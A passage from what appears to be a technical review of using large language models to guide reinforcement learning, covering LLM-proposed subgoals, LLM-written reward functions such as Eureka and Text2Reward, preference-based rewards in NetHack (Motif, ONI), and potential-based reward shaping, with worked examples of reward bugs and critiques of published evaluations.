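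With positional and representation-based subgoals, the student followed correct plans with errors added at Llama's error rate, rather than Llama's own plans. This requires correct subgoals for every training layout, and anyone who has those could train the student without an LLM. The surrogate also can't reproduce errors that depend on the layout if it places them at random. For language-based subgoals, the team instead used Llama's real output and trained only on the 1,000 layouts.

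The artificial errors are useful if a real LLM will supply the subgoals later. In follow-up experiments in 2025, the team trained students with positional subgoals and then tested them with subgoals from Llama. Students trained on perfect subgoals succeeded in 73% of episodes on average, compared with 98% for those trained with the surrogate.

Students generally learned fastest when the subgoals had Llama's error rate, though on the easier tasks the form of the subgoal mattered more than the choice of LLM. On KeyCorridorS6R3, DeepSeek named the right object least often of the three LLMs, yet its student learned fastest with representation-based subgoals. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's wrong subgoals were often closer to the student, so the student collected small bonuses early and learned to follow subgoals. The follow-up supported this explanation, as a student that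 first practised on nearby subgoals later learned faster from the surrogate's subgoals.

The ranking of the three forms is less certain. In the 2024 study, positional subgoals did poorly on that large map even when perfect, because they led the student into walls. In the follow-up, positional subgoals needed slightly fewer steps there than representation-based ones. One study used five training runs and the other used three, so neither ranking is reliable.

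The paper reports convergence up to 30 to 200 times faster than AMIGo and L-AMIGo, two recent baselines in which a second neural network learns from scratch to propose goals for the student. L-AMIGo expresses those goals in language. The figure counts only the student's training steps, not the LLM queries or the oracle's work. The team did not compare against ELLM because they considered its purpose too different for a meaningful test. The follow-up reports 90–99% fewer training steps, a 10- to 100-fold reduction, and notes that in several tasks the older methods had still not succeeded after a billion steps.

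A method that has to discover useful subgoals is bound to be slower than one that receives mostly correct ones. The speed-up is good evidence that rewarding the agent for the right intermediate steps works, but weak evidence about the LLM's contribution, because a hand-written list of "key, door, ball" would probably produce a similar speed-up on the KeyCorridor tasks.

**The bonus mattered more than seeing the subgoal.** The team also tested the two separately, using Llama's error rate and representation-based subgoals. Students that saw the current subgoal but earned no bonus learned only the short tasks. Students that earned the bonus without seeing the subgoal did about as well as students given both. This may explain why naming subgoals in the observation did not help Jain and Grossmann's agent, which received no bonus for reaching them.

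If the subgoals affect only the reward, the student's policy is an ordinary π(a | o) and needs no LLM, surrogate or oracle at deployment. The student learns only a little more slowly without seeing the subgoals. In the follow-up, seeing them sped up learning by only about 12–20% on two of the tasks.

### When the planner stays

Other systems still use the plan after training. *Benefits of Using LLM for Long-Term Planning with Distilled Subtask Model* (Pluškoski, Ciganović et al., 2026) does this in MiniGrid to avoid building a surrogate. Qwen3 30B reads a description of the rooms once, at the start of each episode, and lists steps from a fixed set: go to an object, pick it up, toggle it, or go to the goal. A small policy carries out the steps and performs MiniGrid's "done" action to mark a step as finished, which brings up the next one.

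The team trained a separate PPO expert for each kind of step and then distilled the experts into one policy. Distillation helped only when that policy had already learned all the steps by PPO. When it started from random weights, the distilled policy did worse than PPO alone. Together with the LLM, the final policy outperformed a single PPO policy trained on the whole task. In the ten episodes the team examined individually, the single policy solved none of those that needed several steps, and every failure of the combined system came from its small policy. Errors add up over a plan, so if each step succeeds 95% of the time, a four-step plan succeeds 81% of the time.

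Unequal training weakens the comparison. The single policy had three training runs, while the policy that later became the executor had seven before distillation began. More training might have narrowed the gap, though the single policy's task was also much harder.

*LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (Kushawaha, Swikir and Abu-Dakka, 2026) applies the same division of labour to a robot arm. Each skill has its own small network, called an expert, with roughly 340,000 parameters before counting connections to earlier skills. The experts take no language input. An LLM, Qwen2.5 7B, splits an instruction into subtasks and picks an expert for each by comparing written descriptions. If no expert succeeds, the LLM triggers training of a new one. In one simulated test, the researchers withheld the skill for opening a drawer. The LLM tried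 the experts for opening a door and for reaching, both failed, and the system trained a new one.

On a real arm, the system emptied a glass, hung up another, opened a box, put a bowl and a cup inside, and closed it. It completed all six stages in four of five trials, or about 96% per stage if the stages are independent. The stages were in the same order in every trial, so the result is better evidence of the skills than of the planning. Each expert on the real arm learned from 30 human demonstrations, and none of that training signal came from the LLM.

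In *LLM-TALE*, the method of Luijkx, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Task- and Affordance-Level Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, the plan stays but the LLM does not. GPT-4o writes the plan before training, and the system stores it as code. The plan is a series of "pick" and "transport" steps, each with a target pose for the gripper. A hand-written controller moves the gripper toward the target in a straight line, and the learned policy adds a correction:

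a = a_controller + a_learned.

The agent earns a dense reward for getting closer to the target and a much larger one for finishing the task. In 15 trials with a real robot arm that had to put an open box into a cupboard, the combination of plan and learning succeeded 14 times. The controller following the plan alone never succeeded, because it hit the cupboard. The policy had learned movements missing from the plan, such as lifting the box higher before moving it in.

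Some subgoals are hard to specify in words. "Push the block to the right" doesn't specify where to touch the block or at what angle it should end up. In *Dream What I Can*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) replaced the LLM with a video model that generates pictures of intermediate states, and trained a controller with 0.1 billion parameters to reach them. They also tested other kinds of plan with the same controller design.

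| Kind of plan | PushT: pushing a T-shaped block into place | LIBERO-Long: multi-step tasks for a robot arm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Instructions in words | 62.0% | 75.6% |
| Every video frame | 70.0% | 84.0% |
| Pictures at regular intervals | 72.0% | 82.4% |
| Selected pictures | 86.0% | 91.2% |

Written plans helped slightly on one benchmark and hurt slightly on the other. Each result comes from 50 test episodes, so these small differences may be due to chance, but the selected pictures' lead on PushT is too large to be. For manipulation that depends on exact contact, an LLM's verbal plan may therefore add little to a controller already trained on demonstrations.

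These four systems leave different things out of the small controller:

| System | What remains in use after training | What the small controller learns | What it never learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluškoski and colleagues | An LLM, once per episode | To reach, pick up and toggle objects | That a locked door calls for a key |
| Kushawaha and colleagues | An LLM, between subtasks | One manipulation skill per network | What an instruction means, or which skill comes next |
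| Luijkx and colleagues | A stored plan and a hand-written controller | Corrections to straight-line movements | Which object to move next |
| Gao and colleagues | A video model, at regular intervals | Movements that lead to a pictured state | Which intermediate states to aim for |

Keeping the planner leaves the small controller with less to learn and lets an engineer replace the LLM with a better one without retraining the controller. But without the planner, the controller in Pluškoski and colleagues' system would have no subgoal to look for a key when it reached a locked door.

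### Where plans go wrong

**Unreachable subgoals.** In ELLM, 5% of the suggestions were impossible under Crafter's rules. They did little harm because the agent could still earn rewards for the others. In an ordered plan, however, one impossible subgoal blocks all the bonuses after it. If the LLM misreads the map and puts the key's location inside a wall, the student can still solve the room, but it can earn only the final reward for the rest of that episode.

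Luijkx and colleagues have the LLM propose several versions of each step, and the agent learns from experience which to use. For the open box, GPT-4o listed a grasp from the top and one from the side. In state s, the agent picks version gᵢ with a probability proportional to exp(βV(s, gᵢ)) × cᵢ, where V is its estimate of future reward, β sets the weight of that estimate, and cᵢ shrinks every time the agent tries that version. If V is 0.6 for the side and 0.2 for the top, β is 5, and both values of c are 1, the agent chooses the side 88% of the time. If repeated attempts have reduced the side's c to 0.3, this falls to 69%, so the agent keeps testing the alternative. In simulation, the agent learned within about 50,000 steps to prefer the side grasp, since the top grasp made it hard to place the box without spilling. The method only works if the LLM lists at least one feasible version.

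Gao and colleagues select subgoals that are both easy to reach from the previous one and useful for the task, much as SayCan selects skills. Success on LIBERO-Long fell from 91.2% to 74.2% when they ignored usefulness, and to 78.0% when they ignored reachability. In both cases, the controller did slightly worse than with no plan.

The LLM can also omit a necessary subgoal. In ELLM, it never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, which Crafter requires for mining stone. The agent got no reward for making one, so it never reached anything that depends on stone.

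If a plan lists subgoals in the wrong order, the harm depends partly on how a programmer wrote the test for completing each subgoal. Suppose the plan for the room puts the door before the key. The student picks up the key and gets no bonus, because the current subgoal is the door. It then opens the door and earns that bonus. The next subgoal is to pick up the key, which the student is already holding. If the test checks what the student is carrying, it succeeds at once, but if the test checks for the act of picking up, it has to drop the key and pick it up again.

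**Faulty completion tests.** ELLM's Crafter test checked whether the agent had tried an action in front of the right object. An agent that tried to mine stone without a pickaxe could therefore earn the reward even though nothing happened. Du and colleagues also tried a trained captioner, a network that describes each step in text. It missed 11% of achievements on average, and it missed "chop grass" every time because people had described the result (collecting a sapling) instead of the action. It also credited the agent with things it had not done, often when two achievements shared a word such as "wood" or "stone". With this captioner, the agent explored fairly well, but less well than with perfect captions.

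During training, such errors distort the reward. In systems that keep their planner after training, they can also make the plan fail. Pluškoski and colleagues' policy determines when a step is finished, and the LLM doesn't check. If the policy signals "done" before it has the key, the system sends it to the locked door anyway. SayCan similarly can't easily react when a skill fails despite a high estimated chance of success. Kushawaha and colleagues measure how far the object is from its target and report this to the LLM, which is safer but requires knowing where every object is.

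A student may learn to collect bonuses without ever finishing the task. ELLM rewards each goal at most once per episode, which prevents the simplest form of this problem, where the agent repeats one easy achievement. Du and colleagues found this rule essential. An ordered plan gives the same protection because each subgoal earns a bonus only once.

Even a bonus given only once can distort behaviour. In Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues' settings, the student receives nearly 0.2 for reaching a subgoal early and about 0.97 for finishing the room quickly. With γ at 0.99, a bonus of 0.2 offsets a delay of roughly 20 steps in reaching the goal tile. A student next to the goal would therefore gain by walking up to 20 steps out of its way for a subgoal that the LLM named by mistake. Raising α makes such detours more attractive, and the team kept it low because a high value makes the student too dependent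 on the accuracy of the subgoals. Potential-based shaping, which rewards the discounted change in a score attached to each state, removes the incentive for such detours under certain conditions.

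## Having the LLM write the reward function

In most of the systems described so far, researchers decided how much reward to give for a subgoal and when to give it. An LLM can make these decisions instead by writing the reward function as a short program. The program takes almost no compute to run at every step, so training involves the LLM only when the function needs changing.

### From a task description to revised code

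*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares methods of this kind, divides their work into five stages:

1. The LLM reads a description of the task and information about the environment, often its source code, and writes several candidate reward functions. The researchers withhold any reward that comes with the environment.
2. A program checks the candidates for coding errors. Some methods also check whether a candidate ranks recorded successes above recorded failures.
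3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm trains at least one student on each remaining candidate.
4. The method scores the students, usually by how well they do the task. It may also record how each term of the reward changed during training.
5. The method keeps the best candidate, or several, and returns the code and results to the LLM, which writes new versions.

The study reports a round of the method that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eureka*, using a simulated robot arm that had to press a button. The LLM wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed the checks, and each trained a student for a million steps. The best student succeeded 89% of the time and the worst never did, so code that runs without errors may still be useless as a reward.

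### A reward function for the room, with a bug

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, tested such functions on key-and-door tasks in MiniGrid, with PPO as the learning algorithm. Their functions receive the environment's own reward, a record called `info` that includes what the agent is carrying and a description of events, and a store called `state` that lasts for one episode. An LLM might write this for the room:

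```python
def reward_fn(obs, action, reward, terminated, truncated, info, state):
    bonus = 0.0
    if info["carrying"] == "key":
        bonus += 0.05                     # encourage getting the key
    if "opened door" in info["event_text"] and not state.get("door"):
        bonus += 0.3                      # pay once for the door
        state["door"] = True
    return reward + bonus, state
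```

The function gives the door bonus only once, because it records in `state` that the bonus has been given. It keeps no such record for the key bonus, so the student receives 0.05 on every step that it holds the key. Suppose the student picks up the key at step 6 and opens the door at step 12. If it reaches the goal at step 18, its return is about 1.7, with γ at 0.99. If it stands still in the doorway until step 640, its return is about 5.0. PPO will therefore reinforce standing still, and the reward will keep rising even though the student never finishes the room.

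Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, one of two common faults in their LLM's first attempts. The other was misunderstanding the interface, which would happen here if the environment reported "door unlocked" but the function looked for "opened door". *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) points out that every extra term gives the policy something new to exploit.

To catch flooding, the team trained a student briefly and flagged a warning if its average reward was above 0.5 but its success rate was below 20%. The student in the doorway would trigger this warning. The LLM then received its old code, the training results and the warning, and rewrote the reward function, up to three times.

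On the 8×8 version of the room, PPO succeeded in 2.3% of episodes without extra reward and 97.6% with the revised functions. On a harder task, KeyCorridor, success rose from 31.2% with the LLM's first attempt to 86.7% after revision. But on a 5×5 room that PPO already solved 99.8% of the time, the first attempt lowered success to 85.3%, and revision only brought it back to 99.7%. In a small room with lava, PPO succeeded in 54.4% of episodes even with the revised functions, compared with 64.4% without extra reward.

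A better prompt may explain much of the improvement. The team also gave the first attempt a full description of the interface and the same general warnings about faults. Revision then had no reliable advantage in any of six tests across three LLMs and two tasks, after correction for multiple comparisons.

The success rate varied far more with which reward function the LLM happened to write than with randomness in training. In the 8×8 room, its standard deviation was 47.5 percentage points across generated functions and 0.3 across training runs. A spread that wide means most functions either worked or failed outright.

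### Text2Reward and Eureka

Two systems from 2023 established the approach. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao et al., 2023) had GPT-4 write reward functions from a one-sentence instruction, an outline of the environment as Python classes, and descriptions of helpful functions. Some runs also included a worked example from another task. Running the code and returning any error messages to the LLM cut the share of faulty reward functions from 10% to nearly zero.

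On 13 of 17 robot-arm tasks, students trained on the LLM's reward functions succeeded about as often and learned about as fast as students trained on expert-written ones, or did better. On a door-opening task, the LLM's function beat the expert's partly because it left out the final stage, steadying the door, which made the behaviour easier to learn. The system also taught simulated walking robots six new movements, such as a back flip, with success rates of at least 94%. The researchers judged success themselves from videos.

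Text2Reward trains on one reward function instead of searching through large batches of candidates. A person then watches a video of the result and comments on it. In a cube-stacking task, two rounds of comments raised the success rate from zero to nearly 100% when the first function was reasonably good. Training one policy took from half an hour to ten hours, depending on the task, on a single A10G graphics processor (GPU).

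Eureka replaces the person with a much larger search. Its LLM, also GPT-4, receives the task description and the part of the source code that computes the observations. A human also writes a fitness function F that scores a trained policy on the real task. Eureka searches for reward code R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy the learning algorithm produces from R. In each round, the LLM writes 16 reward functions and PPO trains one student on each. The LLM then receives the code of the function whose student scores highest on F, and a record of how each term in that function changed during training. Removing this record lowered the average score across nine of the tasks by 28.6%.

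Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot. They report that it outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of the tasks (24 of 29), but in their detailed results those 24 include ties. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale where the expert's reward scores 1 and the task's own unshaped measure scores 0. They limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 so a few extreme successes would not dominate the average.

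The search took a lot of compute. Five searches of five rounds with 16 functions each make 400 candidates per task, or 11,600 for all 29 tasks. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, so the five searches for a task took less than 40 GPU-days. The experts' rewards had presumably taken trial and error too, but nobody counted it. PPO's settings also suited those rewards because researchers had tuned them together.

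### LEARN-Opt: no source code and no human-made score

Somebody has to write F before Eureka can start. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a system meant to remove this requirement. It starts from a written description of the robot and its goal. One LLM call lists what each number in the state and action means, and others write the reward functions. The LLM also writes three analysis programs, each of which computes its own measure of success from the recorded movements and ranks the students. The candidate with the most votes from these programs wins the round. In the experiments, somebody still had to read the source code, because the written descriptions drew partly on it.

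LEARN-Opt and Eureka each ran ten times on five tasks, using the small model GPT-4.1 nano. Each search tried 40 reward functions. Students were then retrained on each search's final function with four new random seeds and scored with human-made measures. In the table, "mean" is the average over the ten searches and "best" is the top search.

| Task and measure | Expert's reward | LEARN-Opt, mean / best | Eureka, mean / best |
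|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole: squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 5.59 / 3.40 | 5.02 / 4.52 |
| Quadcopter: distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.75 / 0.39 | 0.54 / 0.34 |
| Ant: forward speed | 7.04 | 5.30 / 8.07 | 5.55 / 7.82 |
| Humanoid: forward speed | 5.79 | 4.46 / 5.42 | 3.99 / 5.90 |
| Franka cabinet: share of steps with the drawer open | 0.36 | 0.15 / 0.52 | 0.07 / 0.26 |

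The average search did worse than the expert's reward on all five tasks, with either system. The best of ten searches did better on four of the five, though some of those leads are smaller than the variation between seeds. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that the average candidate fails and that users need several runs. Their results support the stronger conclusion that even the average search winner does worse than the expert's reward on these tasks, because each of the ten functions in an average had already been selected as the best of 40.

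Doing several runs helps only if the user can tell which one succeeded. The "best" column relies on the human-made measures that LEARN-Opt is supposed to make unnecessary. When LEARN-Opt also had those measures during the search, its average on the Ant task rose from 5.30 to 7.01, and the standard deviation across searches fell from 2.50 to 0.41. The benefit was smaller on most other tasks, and on Cartpole the average got worse.

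### Writing the reward in stages or tuning it in parts

The Progress Reward Model makes the LLM's job easier by splitting the task first. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, ask GPT-4o for a list of stages, a function that determines the current stage, and a function Φ that measures overall progress. Φ is the number of completed stages plus the fraction of the current one, so in the room it would be 1 when the student has just picked up the key. The reward for moving from state s to s′ is

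γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), plus a bonus for completing the task.

This removes the incentive to stand still. A student that waits with Φ at 1 and γ at 0.99 gets 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 per step. If the reward were Φ itself, the student would get 1 per step for doing nothing. When Zhang and colleagues used Φ directly as the reward, the total reward kept rising while the success rate rose and then fell.

They tested the method on ten tasks from Meta-World and five from ManiSkill, another set of simulated robot-arm tasks, with five training runs per task. It did better than ELLM, Text2Reward and the expert-written rewards on nearly all of them. On two hard tasks, taking an object out of a hole and setting a peg upright, it succeeded almost every time while the others stayed below 15%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the team had to adapt ELLM to robots and, for seven tasks, reused Text2Reward's functions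 from 2023, which an older LLM had written. But the team generated new functions for the two hard tasks.

Stages don't prevent coding errors. In the paper's example function for picking up and placing an object, progress climbs to nearly 3 in the third stage and then drops to 1 in the last. Using this Φ directly as the reward would encourage a student to hold the object just short of the goal. The function also divides by the distance the object has moved so far instead of the object's initial distance from the goal. If the object has moved one centimetre and is 20 centimetres from the goal, this stage's progress comes out as 1 − 20 = −19 when it should be near 0.

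*Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Mo, 2026) looks for weak points in individual reward terms. It has the LLM write each term several times, then compares the versions' text and, using a neural network, their meaning. A term's uncertainty is 1 minus the higher of the two similarity scores. The LLM rewrites the most uncertain terms. Bayesian optimisation then tunes each term's weights and thresholds separately, using the results so far to choose which settings to try next.

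Mo used the same 29 tasks as Eureka:

| Method | Nine single-robot tasks (expert = 1) | 20 two-handed tasks (success rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's reward | 1.00 | 45.90% |
| Eureka | 2.66 | 55.30% |
| Text2Reward | 2.78 | 56.87% |
| Chain of Uncertain Rewards | 5.62 | 65.63% |

The average of 5.62 is possible only without Eureka's limit of 3 per task, so a few very high scores may account for much of the lead on the nine tasks. The success rates don't have this problem, but the paper gives no spread across training runs for either column. The uncertainty score measures agreement, not correctness, so if the LLM writes the faulty key bonus the same way every time, the score is 0 and the bug stays. Separate tuning has a similar limit, because whether a key bonus is too large depends on the rewards for the door and the goal.

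### How the knowledge reaches the student

With all of these methods, the student learns only from reward, without access to the code, the LLM's reasoning or a recommended action. In the room, the LLM's plan may correctly put the key first, but a bonus for picking up the key has no effect until the student happens to pick it up. A bonus for each step closer to the key would help sooner. Even then, the student gets only one number per step and has to find out by trial and error which actions raise it.

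An advantage of having the LLM write the reward function is that it needn't be able to perform the task itself. In Eureka's most striking result, a simulated five-fingered hand spun a pen. GPT-4 wrote the reward, but the policy learned the finger movements through PPO, first by turning the pen to random positions and then by following a set pattern.

The reward function can also use privileged information, such as the key's exact position, because nobody runs it after training. The student still has to act on its own observations, so if the key is out of view, a reward for approaching it will appear random given those observations. In the Progress Reward Model, however, the student receives a numerical encoding of the current stage's description, so the function that determines the stage must still run after training, though the LLM need not. Without this input, the student learned more slowly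 but still did better than Text2Reward.

The LLM's knowledge reaches the policy through a learning algorithm, so a reward function that works in one training run may fail in another. LEARN-Opt's best result on the cabinet task was 0.82 with the random seed used during the search, but 0.52 with new seeds. Someone who only needs a policy can keep the student that scored 0.82, but more students trained with the same reward function will probably score around 0.52.

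### Choosing by the test score and counting discarded runs

Eureka uses F both to choose reward functions and to report how good they are, which tends to overstate their quality. Suppose 16 functions are equally good, but chance in training makes their scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest score will, on average, be about 9 points above the true level.

Ma and colleagues remove part of this effect by training five new students on the final function. But their main results come from the best of the five searches and use each student's highest score on F from ten points during training. Students trained on the expert's reward are also scored at the best of ten points, but that reward is a single function compared against the best of up to 400. A method can avoid using F to choose among these points by keeping the version of the student that earned the most from the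 generated reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found this to be one of only four design choices, out of 30, that clearly helped.

Even a reliable estimate of F is of little use if a student can exploit F. In the same study, nine of 67 students trained to make a humanoid robot walk or crawl scored above 75% on the benchmark's measure, but the two raters, both authors, judged the movements of all nine unnatural. A hand-written program that made the robot hop while facing backward scored about as well. Another student, trained to scratch a patient's itch, scored well even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than three kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

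The total number of training steps is the number of searches × rounds × functions per round × steps per training run, plus the steps in the final training run. In the button-pressing example, the winning function's learning curve covers one million steps, but the round used eight million. Five such rounds would use 40 million. Suppose a search tests 400 candidates and produces a function that halves the training time compared with an expert's. If every run in the search was as long as a normal training run, the function has to train 800 more students before it saves as many steps as the search used. The search is much easier to justify if no existing reward solves the task.

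Smaller searches are easier to justify. Wang and colleagues used at most 4,500 episodes per task, including short trial runs, compared with 3,000 for ordinary training. They had the LLM write a few reward functions and kept the best one, which was competitive with repeated diagnosis and revision using the same number of episodes.

A fairer comparison gives every method the same number of training runs. *Beyond Scripted Search* (2026) does this by plotting the best score so far against the number of reward functions tried, up to 72 or 128 depending on the type of task. When *A Bird's-Eye View* gave six published methods equal training budgets, most performed about the same. The exception was REvolve, which keeps a population of reward functions and combines them. It led on three of four sets of tasks.

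Later rounds also brought smaller gains, probably because the LLM mostly adjusted the weights of existing terms. *RF-Agent* (2026) tries to avoid this by arranging the reward functions in a search tree, so that the LLM can return to earlier ideas and develop them in different directions. Mo reports that rewriting uncertain terms cut training iterations by 20%, but doesn't give the total number of training runs, so it is unclear how much of the lead over Eureka would remain if both methods had the same number of runs.

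## Rewards from the LLM's judgements, and shaping that preserves the goal

A reward function written as code can only use facts that a program can look up, such as what the agent is carrying. Many signs of progress are hard to express that way, but an LLM may recognise them from a short description of what just happened. Its judgements can serve as extra reward. Like a badly written bonus, they can change which behaviour earns the most reward, so the student may learn something other than the task.

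### From judgements to numbers

The simplest method is to give the LLM a description of a state or step, ask it for a label such as "helpful" or a number from 0 to 10, and use the result as the agent's reward. Because the LLM judges each state separately, its scale may vary, so a 7 for one state may mean the same as a 5 for another.

Comparisons don't need a scale. The LLM reads descriptions of two observations, o₁ and o₂, and picks the one that shows more progress. A small neural network, the reward model r_φ, then learns to give the preferred observation the higher number. The Bradley-Terry model converts two such numbers into a probability:

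P(o₁ ≻ o₂) = exp r_φ(o₁) / [exp r_φ(o₁) + exp r_φ(o₂)].

Training minimises the average over all judged pairs of

L(φ) = −[y log P(o₁ ≻ o₂) + (1 − y) log P(o₂ ≻ o₁)],

where y is 1 if the LLM preferred o₁, 0 if it preferred o₂, and ½ if it preferred neither. Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to "The door opens." and 0 to "It's a wall." The formula then gives the door an 82% chance of being the preferred message. The loss is 0.20 if the LLM did prefer the door and 1.70 if it preferred the wall.

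This loss depends only on the difference between the two numbers, so adding 10 to all of them doesn't change it. The shift does matter once an agent trains on the numbers, because earning at least 10 at every step would cause reward flooding. Anyone who uses such a model therefore has to choose a zero point.

### Motif and ONI: judging messages in NetHack

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, trained agents this way for NetHack, a dungeon game whose layout changes every time. The game shows a short text message on 10–20% of its screens, so nobody had to write captions. The method, also called Motif, had four steps:

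1. Ten agents trained on the game's score for a billion steps each. Recordings made at regular intervals supplied messages from good and bad play.
2. Llama 2 70B compared 500,000 pairs of messages. It never saw the map or the agent's actions.
3. A small network learned a reward for each message from these choices.
4. PPO trained a new agent on this reward, either alone or added to the environment's own.

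The agent received a reward of r_φ(m)/N(m)³ for a message m if r_φ(m) was above the median, and nothing otherwise. N(m) is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode, so the reward for the second appearance is an eighth of the first, and the total from endless repetition is only about 1.2 times the first. Without this division, the method failed. The LLM favoured messages about armour and weapons, and the agent kept pursuing them even though it had no actions for using those items.

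An agent trained on Motif's reward alone ended with a higher game score than one trained on the score. It killed more monsters and lived longer, while the other agent rushed down into levels it was too weak for. On tasks that give a reward only for reaching the third or fourth level, agents trained on the task reward alone never succeeded, but Motif's agents made clear progress.

One task rewarded finding the Oracle, a character deep in the dungeon. With both rewards combined, the agent succeeded about 30% of the time, although it almost never left the first level. It had learned to wait for a yellow mould, kill it and eat the corpse, which causes hallucinations. Monsters then appear as other characters, and when one looked like the Oracle, the environment counted the task as done. An agent trained only on the task reward did not find this trick. When Klissarov and colleagues required the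 agent to be sober, it still succeeded, but less often. They also reworded the LLM's prompt without changing its meaning, and the resulting agent went down the dungeon to find the real Oracle. The wording of a prompt can therefore determine what an agent learns, even though the prompt affects the agent only indirectly.

Motif needs a stock of recordings, and these came from agents that already had a frequent reward, the game score. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, removed this requirement with a system called ONI. As the student plays, ONI sends new messages to Llama 3.1 8B on a separate machine, and training continues without waiting for the answers. Over two billion steps and about 20 hours, the LLM judged roughly 810,000 messages, or one for every 2,500 steps. The team tried three kinds of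 reward:

- **Retrieval** stores the LLM's label for a message, 1 for helpful and 0 for unhelpful, and pays it whenever the same message returns.
- **Classification** trains a small network to predict the label, so it also covers messages that the LLM has not judged.
- **Ranking** uses pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss, as Motif does.

Classification matched Motif on three of four tasks and did somewhat worse on the Oracle task, but it didn't need the extra billion steps Motif used for recordings. Ranking was not significantly better than yes-or-no labels, possibly because agents see only a small share of the game's messages early in a game. When the team kept only 1% of the labels, retrieval did much worse but classification did not.

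A variant of ELLM that used no LLM did nearly as well on these tasks. It used stored word vectors to compare each message with a single sentence describing good play. It failed when the instructions became more complex. Given "collect gold but do not kill monsters" and then the opposite, it produced two agents that behaved almost identically, while ONI's agents followed their instructions. So for simple goals, much of the useful knowledge was in the human-written sentence, which already mentioned monsters, gold and stairs. Motif also worked without such hints, though less well.

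Larger LLMs helped in Motif's tests with Llama 2. But when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif on two tasks with Llama 3.1, they found no significant difference between the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter models.

### Shaping that leaves the best policies unchanged

Neither system guarantees that the best policy for the combined reward is also the best for the original task. Potential-based shaping does, under certain conditions. Its formula is the one in the Progress Reward Model, where Φ, called the potential, can be any score for states:

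F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that this preserves the best policies. The proof rests on adding up the shaping rewards over an episode of T steps, each discounted to the start:

- Step 1 contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀).
- Step 2 contributes γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁).
- Step 3 contributes γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂), and so on.

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does every later term except the last. The sum "telescopes" to

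γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the potential is 0 in every state that ends an episode, the discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ(s₀). The agent can't influence its starting state, so shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount and preserves their ranking. The optimal Q(s, a) becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s), which shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. This holds even if the scores are completely wrong.

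The condition that final states have a potential of 0 is easy to overlook. Suppose γ is 0.95, the goal gives a reward of 1, and the shortest route takes ten steps, for a return of 0.95⁹ = 0.63. An LLM wrongly gives the goal a potential of 0 and a lava tile three steps away a potential of 1. If the lava tile keeps that potential when the agent dies there, dying is worth 0.95³ = 0.86, more than reaching the goal. Setting the potential of both final states to 0 removes the problem. If a time limit cuts the episode short at step T, a remainder of γᵀΦ(s_T) may be left. In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026), with a limit of 324 steps and γ at 0.99, this remainder is at most 4% of the largest potential.

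*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that, contrary to a common claim, some or even all steps of a loop may earn shaping reward. No policy can raise its return by looping, however, because the shaping terms telescope. The theorem's converse is that, among rewards that depend only on the transition, no other form preserves the best policies in every environment, apart from rescaling the original reward. Most of the bonuses and reward code in earlier systems lack this form. Wang and colleagues note that their own generated rewards are not guaranteed to preserve the best policies.

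The theorem applies to the best policies, which a student may never find. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* gives an example in which the potential is the negative of the straight-line distance to the goal, divided by the largest distance. Halfway to the goal, the potential is −0.5, and the best forward step earns a shaping reward of at most 0.12. Stepping into lava ends the episode, which raises the potential to 0 and gives the agent an immediate shaping reward of 0.5. Over a whole episode, the shaping rewards add up to the same amount either way. But a student whose critic can't yet predict later rewards responds only to the larger immediate reward for stepping into lava.

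Potential-based shaping would not have prevented the hallucination trick either, since the trick earned the environment's own reward.

The potential may also change during training, as long as each term in the shaping reward uses the potential that applied when the agent was in that term's state. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses this to improve a potential derived from a vision-language model while the agent learns.

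### When the subgoal changes in mid-episode

Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026), in *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, apply the theorem to a student that follows an LLM's subgoals. The LLM scores how close state s is to completing subgoal g, and this score, multiplied by a constant, becomes the potential Φ(s, g). They claim that the best policies stay the same however wrong the scores are, and under any rule for choosing the next subgoal that depends on the state and the current subgoal. Their shaping reward is

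F = γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g).

Both terms use the subgoal that applied when the step began. Their algorithm does the same, since it calculates the reward first and only then checks whether to move to the next subgoal. The sum telescopes as long as the subgoal stays the same. But suppose it changes when the student reaches state s_t. The step into s_t adds γᵗΦ(s_t, old), the next step subtracts γᵗΦ(s_t, new), and the two don't cancel. With potentials of 0 in final states, the total is

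−Φ(s₀, g₀) + the sum, over all changes of subgoal, of γᵗ[Φ(s_t, old) − Φ(s_t, new)].

The published proof leaves out this second part on the mistaken grounds that the rule for choosing subgoals doesn't affect the argument. The rule matters because the student's behaviour determines which subgoals it completes and when.

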